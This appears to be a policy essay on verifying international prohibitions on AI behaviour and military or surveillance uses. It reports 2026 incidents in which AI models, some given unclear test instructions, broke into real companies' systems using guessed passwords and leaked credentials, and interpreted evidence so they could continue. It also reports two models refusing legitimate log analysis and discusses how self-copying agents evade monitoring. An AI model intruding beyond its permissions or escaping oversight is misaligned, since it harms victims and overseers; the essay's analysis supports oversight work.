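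Google's model also encountered a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It guessed passwords to get into one system and used credentials from public software repositories to enter two others, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. It stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quotes a Google executive who explained the company's earlier silence by saying that "the model acted appropriately". The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google saw no need to disclose the incident publicly.

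It is unclear whether these attacks would count as violations of a ban on unauthorized intrusion. The victims had not authorized them, but people had ordered the models to attack something without stating which systems were off limits, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Constantin therefore treats the affair as largely one supplier's failure to contain its tests. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. By September it had concluded that its models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic edited the PyPI record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

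The developer had all the records and still changed its classification of the same acts within two months. Two hostile governments could argue over how to classify such acts for much longer, so a treaty would do better to forbid any entry into a system without its owner's consent, whatever the model believed.

### What could a foreign government have learned alone?

Even without access to American developers, Chinese intelligence could have seen some traces of the attacks. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, and the PyPI software was public for an hour. But Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic methods that ordinary criminals use. An analyst who recorded the attacks would have had little reason to suspect an AI system, and even less basis for identifying its developer.

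The Hugging Face attack was more conspicuous. Fortune (2026) puts it at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but a passage quoted by Cyber Daily shows that it did not know which model was behind the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day without realizing that its own models were responsible. It made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. A foreign government with Hugging Face's logs would have been no better able to identify who was responsible.

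Even analyzing the victim's logs took some effort. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused to do it because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

People who talked were a better source. The Information reported Meta's case and the Wall Street Journal reported Google's before the companies confirmed them, so a foreign government could have learned of both from the press. A spy at Irregular, which ran tests for four leading developers, might have learned even more.

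A government with permission to test a model can find such behavior itself. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which gave the model internet access by design. But the institute had the developer's consent, which a rival state would have to negotiate.

After the disclosures, a rival could study only one record in detail, because Anthropic published the PyPI transcript but withheld the others to protect the victims. METR, by contrast, negotiated wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Everything else a foreign government knew about the internal details of these incidents came from the companies' own descriptions.

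### The US-China incident channel

A state that can see little of a rival's deployed systems could instead rely on the rival to report incidents. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, at a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which is based on a White House fact sheet, mentions no definition of an incident, deadline for reporting one or means of checking a report. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra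 and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

A channel can be useful without verification. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires no strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. In his view, named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. But a channel only helps if somebody answers, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

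The duty to report nuclear accidents is firmer. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. A member must immediately notify other countries of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect their safety, and must give the accident's time, place and nature. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though a state may report them voluntarily.

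The convention gives nobody a right to inspect the site, but other states can measure radiation. A Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. Other states are therefore likely to notice a large release, but the state responsible may still deny it. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. An AI intrusion releases nothing that a neighboring state can measure, and the victim may never notice it.

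### Would states report their own failures?

Rival states might report honestly because neither government wants AI systems outside human control. If one state's system is copying itself across foreign networks, that state may need other countries' help to stop it. A warning could also keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

A state also has reasons to keep quiet. A report reveals what its models can do and how poorly its companies control them. It can also bring legal trouble, as when a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face breach. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that the developers would lose business. Either government could also use the other's admitted failure against it. Relations between the two were poor, and on September 8 three US agencies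 had accused six Chinese firms of copying American models' outputs, an accusation China rejected.

Suppose a state loses 2 by reporting an incident, after subtracting whatever it gains from warning its rival, and loses 10 if it hides the incident and the rival traces it. The state does better to report only if the chance of being traced is above 20 percent. If an agent is still loose, the gain from a warning may outweigh every loss from reporting, so the state would report it even if the chance of being traced were low. If a failure is already contained and the victim hasn't noticed it, the gain is small and the chance of being traced is low. Yet a rival would most like to know about these failures, because they are early evidence of a dangerous tendency.

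Fear of exposure can't fully explain why the companies disclosed cases in 2026. Meta and Google confirmed theirs after journalists had found them, but Anthropic reported intrusions that the victims had missed. Anthropic had OpenAI's example to follow and publicly favors a verifiable slowdown of AI development. A government would not necessarily have similar motives for informing a rival.

A government can also report only what it knows. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, asked whether the two states would use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok describe private companies as the missing element. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of frontier models. Such a law would help Washington learn sooner what companies already know, but not what they have yet to discover. Even if the channel had existed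 in the spring of 2026, Washington could not have used it then to report any of that spring's intrusions, because the developers didn't yet know about them.

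## What can a rival see of internal and classified systems?

A ban on AI behavior works only if somebody notices the behavior. Customers, researchers, competitors and journalists can all observe a model that is sold publicly. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company that built it has no such observers, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. A model on a classified government network is even harder to observe, because anyone who describes what it did may be committing a crime.

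### What developers and governments run in private

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing group Apollo Research, predicts that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first and may never release some of them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company gains a great deal by automating their work, and it can do so without regulators or competitors watching.

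AI companies have already begun using AI to develop AI. Kwon and Casper report that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's code and Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Internal versions of AI models often differ from the ones on sale. Companies commonly use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A rival that bought access to the public version would therefore be testing a different system. The rival's results would also go out of date, because a company can keep training an internal model and split it into variants without announcing a new release. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples,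 a company assesses a model in January and then makes small changes every day. By March the model's abilities may be substantially different, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

Even self-copying, which should be fairly easy to spot when a model leaves a data center, is hard to detect within internal and classified systems. An agent with permission to start other agents makes copies as part of its job. If it makes an unauthorized copy on the company's own servers, the copy doesn't cross the boundary where an inspector might have placed a sensor.

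Governments have their own versions of AI models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company said that only people working in classified environments could use them, and that they refused less often when handling classified material. A Chinese analyst could read the announcement but couldn't use the models.

### What the law reveals

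According to Kwon and Casper, the frontier AI laws of California and New York address internal use more explicitly than the other rules they examined. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight.

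They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't request them. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to outsiders. Amendments took risk assessments of internal models out of the bill's public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

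Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition leaves out much of what a behavior prohibition would forbid. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model that copied itself to a rented server without hurting or deceiving anyone would probably not count.

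Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported either, because the state considered it below the reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

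Kwon and Casper also criticize the law because it doesn't define "extensive" internal use, which triggers some of its duties, and because it gives officials summaries without the underlying test data or any independent way to check them. New York's law has the same weaknesses but requires developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the California approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but concludes that the state needs better ways to assess models and fuller information on serious incidents.

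California can demand more information once it suspects a problem. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state may also get auditors inside the companies, since a September order from the governor asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). California's existing audit laws don't require any developer to be audited.

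Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act probably covers internal deployment, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested this reading. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. The detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process.

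EU and California law both leave out much of what worries a rival most. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

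| Information about an internal model | California regulator | EU regulator | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety framework | Yes | Yes | The published version |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries, usually quarterly | High-level description | No |
| Detailed test results | By subpoena or lawsuit | When the model goes on the market, or on request | Only if the company publishes them |
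| Serious incidents | Yes, if they meet the legal definition | Yes, throughout the model's life | Yearly anonymous summaries from California, starting in 2027 |
| Classified government use | Mostly excluded | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military or national security | Only by agreement or by spying |

A foreign government might learn a little more from court documents in the OpenAI case, but it can't expect much from official channels. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries of internal risk. The federal government might therefore need new legislation before it could routinely collect those summaries, let alone offer them to China under a treaty.

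Outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and the company then widened its coverage. If a developer with access to every server can see only part of what its own agents do, a rival that relies on the developer's reports will usually see less. But if an agent reaches the rival's own networks, the rival may notice it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

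Employees are the most obvious substitute for outside witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes narrowly scoped, non-public whistleblower programs, which would let staff report a violation without publishing their employer's secrets.

Existing whistleblower laws weren't written for treaty verification. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law has no provision for reporting to a treaty inspector. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. That gap is significant because an outside testing firm told Meta and Google about their models'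 break-ins. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

A violation is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of them has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent when 200 people know and 18 percent when 20 do.

The real figures for a classified program would probably be lower, because governments vet the staff for loyalty and an employee who talks to a foreign inspector risks being charged with espionage.

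A further problem with behavior prohibitions is that an agent can break a rule without anyone knowing, whereas the engineers who build a forbidden model know they have built it. Nobody at Anthropic could have reported the 2026 intrusions before the company searched its records. Inspectors could interview operators separately about how often they had to stop an agent by force and compare the answers, but operators can't describe an event that nobody saw.

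### Managed access

Arms inspectors have long worked at sites full of unrelated secrets. Under managed access, the inspected state lets them in but controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host of a challenge inspection to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to inspect. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

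Some of these techniques would transfer to AI. The equivalent of a restricted chemical analysis is a program that searches an agent's logs for a forbidden act, such as starting a copy without a recorded approval, and reports only whether it found one. Logging off the computers would not transfer, because in a data center it would hide the evidence, whereas in a chemical plant it hides information that has little to do with the ban.

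Letting inspectors choose a limited number of places to check also works better for things that stay put. If a site has 100 server rooms and inspectors may choose ten, they have a 10 percent chance of picking the one room that houses a banned model. If they are looking for a single act that took place in one room on one day, and may read only 30 days of the past year's logs from each of the ten rooms, their chance falls to about 0.8 percent. A tip about where and when to look would improve their chances, but an internal system rarely produces one. Kwon and Casper describe the same problem in domestic law, where regulators can demand detailed records only if they already know which company to ask and what to ask for.

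### Hardware that hides its location

Militaries have a particular reason to refuse inspectors, since a rival that knows where their computers are can bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a standard shipping container. Engineers from both states would examine the hardware at a shared facility, then seal it in with sensors that detect tampering. The military could take the container anywhere. The hardware would keep sending the rival state fingerprints of its computations, through a network that the military controls and can use to disguise the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the military would have to bring the container back for inspection.

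The fingerprints would let the inspected state prove later, at a neutral data center, that the computations had followed the rules. The inspecting state would learn whether the chips had complied, but not where they were or what secrets they had processed.

Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and describe three problems. One is that the sensors could give away the location. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see exactly when the container's sensors registered it, and repeat this from several places. Seismic waves travel at roughly 6 kilometers a second, so a reading accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about 600 meters. A sensor that reported times only to the nearest minute would leave an uncertainty of hundreds of kilometers, but it would also be less useful for detecting tampering. Shielding would also help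 hide the location.

Repairs are also difficult, because AI chips often fail and opening the container would break the seal. The military would have to bring the container back or carry enough spare chips to manage without repairs. It might also refuse to produce a complete record of its computations, even in encrypted form, and agree only to aggregate figures.

A more basic limitation for behavior prohibitions is that agents can act outside the container. Harack and colleagues say their method is not enough by itself for computations that use external tools such as the internet, which may raise problems nobody can solve. Yet an agent needs an external connection to break into a network or copy itself to another server. The container would therefore suit a model that analyzes images on a sealed network much better than one built for cyber operations. The method also cannot be used to check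 containers that the state never declared.

### Is an agreement that exempts classified systems worth having?

Given these difficulties, two rivals might agree to leave classified systems out of their agreement. Governments may find this easier to accept. Harack and colleagues observe that states have been more willing to regulate what they build and maintain in peacetime than how they use finished weapons. They sketch a deal in which all major AI development takes place in large data centers at known locations, under close scrutiny, while the military runs finished models in containers with less monitoring. If one state began to abandon the deal, the other could threaten its development sites but not most of its military AI, so neither would gain as much from a surprise attack.

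Such a deal could also make classified systems safer indirectly. If a government builds its version from a company's model, scrutiny of the company may reveal a dangerous tendency before any agency receives the model. Governments also have their own reasons to stop military AI from resisting shutdown, whether or not a rival is watching.

The case against exempting classified systems is that the inspected state decides what is classified. It could move a troublesome project onto a secret network and truthfully report that its declared systems were behaving well. The exemption would also cover the systems most likely to have been built for attacking networks. If one of them escaped and entered a rival's power grid, the rival would have no agreed way to find out whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. A behavior prohibition should help to prevent that kind of crisis.

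How much the exemption weakens a prohibition depends on the type of prohibition. For a capability prohibition, the states could cap the number of exempt chips. With 20,000 chips of the H100's speed, a state could still perform about 6 × 10²⁵ training operations in 90 days, enough to pass the European threshold, but 1,000 chips would allow only a twentieth of that, which is below the threshold. A cap helps much less with a behavior prohibition, because a single dangerous agent may need only a few chips.

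A behavior prohibition with this exemption would in practice cover only commercial AI. It would still have some value, because commercial developers' models carried out all the known intrusions of 2026, but it would do little to reassure either state about the other's military. The two governments could separately agree to report escaped classified agents through their planned incident channel, though neither could be sure that the other was reporting them.

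## What evidence would reveal a banned use?

Even an inspector who could read every record in a rival's data centers, including classified ones, would miss some banned uses, because the same request and answer can be legal for one person and forbidden for another. Harack and colleagues give the example of using a model to find weaknesses in a network, which is useful work if the network's owner hired the user to do it and misuse if the user is a criminal. Whether a use is banned depends on who asked and why, and the model's records may contain only what the user claimed about either.

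Harack and colleagues give four reasons why rules on deployment are harder to enforce than rules on development. People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, which makes rules that account for context hard to write and enforce. Checking how people use a model exposes more private and secret information than checking how a developer trained it. A small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors have to examine a large share of all use. Finally, most methods of confirming that a particular model produced a particular answer are many times slower than producing the answer.

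Cankaya's work on repeating a model's computations exactly has since eased the last problem, because inspectors can repeat a small random sample. But a small sample is likely to miss a rare use. If one conversation in a million breaks the ban, a sample of 3,200 has a 0.3 percent chance of including a violation, and inspectors would still have to recognize it.

States could make banned uses easier to detect by declaring in advance who may ask a model for what. Harack and colleagues call this an inference plan. It could name the model, the chips it will run on, the forbidden subjects and the permissions of each type of customer. For example, it could allow only approved security firms to get help with breaking into networks. Inspectors could confirm beforehand that the chips accept only the approved plan, or check saved conversations against it afterwards.

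An inference plan needs a reliable way to identify users, which Harack and colleagues leave to others. It also can't show what users do with the answers. A military cyber unit permitted to test its own country's networks, for example, could use what it learns to attack another country's.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

The United States and China have already made one statement about a specific use, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024 the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two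 countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Only the American readout adds that the leaders stressed developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

The accounts of the Trump-Xi talks in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 differ much more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in a television interview the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

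| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in military AI | Both leaders stressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | The countries will hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents | AI must be kept under human control |
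| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but under the last, a general might comply by approving an offensive and letting software choose every target. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

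Two weeks before the Shenzhen talks, Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September came without verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. The prospects for anything more binding looked poor in November, when Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the talks.

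The Lima statement is the easiest of these to turn into a checkable claim, because it concerns one decision that very few people can make. But neither government's account defines "control". Suppose an AI warning system reports an incoming attack, recommends a response and gives an officer four minutes to approve it. A human makes the decision, but if officers have learned to approve whatever the system recommends, they may have little control. To judge whether they do, a rival would need to know how the officers behave as well as how the system works.

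### What would a violation look like from outside?

Neither state is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system, so evidence of a violation would have to come mostly from intelligence. Each kind of evidence has plausible innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What might raise suspicion | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Manuals call for a response too fast for officers to deliberate | Leaders have given officers orders in advance, or want a rival to believe that retaliation is certain |
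| Procurement | The nuclear forces buy AI software and chips | The software analyzes radar data or schedules repairs |
| Exercises | Launch crews receive orders seconds after a simulated warning | The planners wrote the orders beforehand to save time |
| Intercepted messages | A launch order shows no sign of human approval | Approval went through another channel, or the message was part of a test |
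| Defectors | An engineer describes software that can issue launch orders | The engineer worked on a prototype that the military abandoned |

A state can also fake some of this evidence. It can publish a reassuring doctrine and follow a secret one, or send false messages that it expects a rival to intercept. Defectors may exaggerate what they know to get asylum.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how hard this evidence is to get. It entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it after talking to Russian specialists. Accounts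 still differ on how much Perimeter could do without its crew. Radar can track a test of the rockets, but their flight looks the same whether a person or a machine ordered the launch.

### How much does one sign prove?

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has handed its launch decision to AI. They then see an exercise in which launch orders follow a warning within seconds. They estimate that 80 percent of states that had broken the ban would hold such an exercise, but so would 20 percent of states that had kept it. The chance that the rival has broken the ban is now

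(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

If 100 states were in the rival's position, 10 would be violators, and 8 of those would hold the exercise. So would 18 of the 90 states that had kept the ban. Although the sign is four times as common among violators, only 8 of the 26 states holding the exercise, or 31 percent, would be violators. This would justify looking harder, but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

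A second sign of the same strength would raise the figure to 64 percent and a third to 88 percent, but only if the signs were independent. A new manual, a large software purchase and a fast exercise might all result from one decision to modernize communications, in which case the second and third signs would add little to the first.

Rarer evidence can be a much stronger sign of a violation, but failing to find it does little to show that a state is complying. Suppose that analysts would intercept a genuine order from an AI system in only 10 percent of violating states, but would mistakenly believe they had intercepted one in just 0.1 percent of compliant states. One intercept would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 10 to 92 percent. Finding no intercept would lower it only to about 9 percent, because most violators would also have kept such an order secret.

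The result also depends on how likely the analysts thought a violation was beforehand. Officials who started at 50 percent would reach 80 percent after seeing the same exercise. Hawks and doves could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to act, much as Americans did over underground nuclear tests. They would also struggle to settle the other numbers, because nobody has a set of known violators in which to measure how often a sign appears. If the rival learned which exercises its enemies were watching for, it could stop holding them.

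### Four ways to check an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack, are easier to examine than a nuclear command system because inspectors can open them and enemies can capture them. Researchers have studied how to verify limits on these weapons for more than a decade, longer than they have studied any other part of AI verification. Harack and colleagues sort the possible methods into four approaches.

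The inspected state could show that the AI has no access to the trigger. An inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, would study the weapon's design, examine the hardware, and somehow repeat the check for every weapon of that type. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to agree to this, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. A state could also get around the limit by having an automated system somewhere else send the signal to fire. The weapon would still be less useful, because it would have to stay in contact with that system and an enemy could jam the connection.

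Alternatively, the state could prove that the weapon lacks the processing power, memory or electricity needed for full autonomy. This too requires revealing the design. The proof might also become invalid over time, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware.

A third approach is to test the AI model and then prove that the weapon runs the tested model. The difficulty is what Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A drone could pass an inspection in the morning and receive a forbidden model in the afternoon, with no visible change. An inspector who finds no forbidden software therefore learns only what that drone was running at the time. Removing a missile's engine, by contrast, takes work to reverse, so an inspection that confirms the removal stays informative for longer.

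Engineers might deal with updates by having the weapon report a fingerprint of its model, which inspectors could check again later, possibly in wreckage. They might also use chips that run only licensed models, or bind a model to a device so that each works only with the other. Binding would also block legitimate updates, and militaries update their software often. All these methods are speculative. Harack and colleagues estimate very roughly that the most practical one, in which each device encrypts its model and reports a fingerprint, might be ready after several years of focused work.

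The first three approaches replace a ban on a use with a limit on the weapon. Only the last checks how people used the weapon, and Harack and colleagues consider this approach the hardest. The weapon's chip could enforce simple rules, just as civilian satellite navigation receivers shut down at the speeds and altitudes of a ballistic missile. But few armies would want a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

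The weapon could instead keep a log for inspectors to read later, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. It would send out fingerprints of the log as it operated, so the state couldn't rewrite the log without being caught. A neutral facility would examine the full record after the war, when the secrets in it mattered less. That delay might be acceptable for deterring illegal attacks, but inspectors would see the log too late to stop one. A weapon that operates for months might not have room for all the data. Even a complete log wouldn't settle every dispute, because judging whether an attack was permitted requires knowing what the commander knew, and legal rules are hard to turn into a program.

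States have moved away from checks of this kind. Most are setting up their own procedures to follow their own interpretation of the rules, and other countries can see very few of the details.

### The drones in Libya

Outsiders may know which weapon was used and still learn little about how it was used, as a case from Libya shows. In March 2021, a UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there in 2020. Forces allied with the UN-recognized government had used drones and other weapons to pursue the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target, among these weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

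The panel described what the drones were programmed to do, but it didn't identify a particular attack in which one had chosen its own target, or say that anyone had died in such an attack. Some news reports nevertheless concluded that a machine had, for the first time, decided by itself to kill someone. The drone's maker, STM, had advertised the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone, but the head of the company said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

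Both could be right, if the drone could attack by itself but its operators never used that mode. Soldiers on the ground would have seen the same explosion either way. Investigators could identify the drone's model from its wreckage, but they would need a surviving log or an operator's honest account to show whether the drone or a person chose the target.

The panel was there to investigate violations of the arms embargo, which were easier to establish. The embargo prohibited deliveries of weapons to Libya, so a Kargu-2 on a Libyan battlefield was evidence of a violation whether a person or software had aimed it. Proving a violation of a treaty that banned only autonomous attacks would have required far more evidence.

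### Uses that leave traces abroad

After a cyberattack, investigators in the victim's country can study the attacker's software, the servers it used and the information it looked for, and compare them with earlier attacks. This makes a cyberattack easier to detect than a change in a rival's nuclear command system.

Attribution is still open to dispute, as the two readouts of the Lima meeting show. The White House said Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that no evidence supports such claims and that China is itself a victim of cyberattacks. The two governments could describe the same conversation in opposite terms because the public can't examine most of the evidence, and publishing it might reveal how American agencies obtained it.

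Even if investigators can identify the AI model behind an attack, knowing where it was developed doesn't tell them where the attacker is from. In his interview after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, according to AsiaOne. But a criminal in a third country could use a Chinese or an American model, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by an American one.

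Influence campaigns are visible because they have to reach an audience. Researchers can collect the posts, and social media companies can look for accounts that share phone numbers, payment details or working hours. Repeated text across many accounts used to give campaigns away, but it is a less useful clue now that a model can write each post differently. Harack and colleagues expect that even a complete database of a model's answers would match posts to their source only imperfectly, because users can edit the text before posting it. And an account that spreads a government's views may belong to a sincere supporter.

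A state that uses AI to surveil its own population may leave no evidence abroad. The cameras, data, computers and police are all inside the country, and the people being watched may not know that AI singled them out. Evidence tends to come from procurement notices, leaked files and people who have left the country. In 2019, for example, Human Rights Watch analyzed a copy of a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China, and worked out which kinds of people and behavior the system flagged for officers to investigate. A foreign government could collect similar evidence, but only if somebody obtained the software.

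The three uses also differ in who has an interest in checking for them. A state whose power grid is under attack will spend heavily on finding the culprit. It may object when a rival surveils its own citizens, but this puts it in less danger, so it has less reason to risk a valuable spy to prove the surveillance is happening.

### What AI companies see of their users

A company that runs a model on its own servers has evidence that foreign intelligence agencies can't easily match. It can see what a user asked for, how the requests changed over time, and which accounts seem to be linked. It may also know the user's payment details and approximate location. Some of the best public evidence of governments misusing AI therefore comes from AI companies' threat reports.

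In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, successfully in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defenses. Each small task looked acceptable under that story, and Anthropic recognized the campaign only by looking at the activity as a whole.

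Outsiders had little evidence to check this account against. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details, such as server addresses, that would let other organizations search their own networks for the same attackers. A rival government would also object that an American company was both the main source of the evidence and the one judging it.

OpenAI's reports have occasionally revealed plans for surveillance, the use that leaves the fewest traces abroad. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other people labeled high-risk. The request is good evidence that somebody was interested in such a system, but not that anyone built one, and OpenAI had no way to see what the user did outside ChatGPT.

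A case that OpenAI reported in February 2025 shows this limit even more clearly. Users probably from China had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring Western social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. OpenAI learned of the tool only because its developers wanted programming help. The tool itself seemed to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama.

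Incident counts in such reports are therefore a poor guide to which governments misuse AI most. Suppose a state carries out 100 banned operations, 20 of them with one company's model, and the company detects half of those 20. The company's report will list 10. A second state that carries out 100 banned operations entirely on its own servers won't appear in the report, so it may look like the one keeping the agreement. States with strong AI industries, including the United States and China, are best able to do this.

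## How could an alleged banned use be investigated?

Intelligence or a company's report may give one state grounds to accuse another of a banned use, but the accused state can deny it, and other governments must then decide whom to believe. Chemical weapons have raised the same problem for decades, and since 2014 governments have created three bodies to investigate attacks in Syria. These bodies have often established that someone used a chemical weapon. Identifying who was responsible took longer and required separate political permission. One of the bodies lost that permission in 2017, after little more than two years, when Russia blocked the renewal of its mandate.

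### Who may say what

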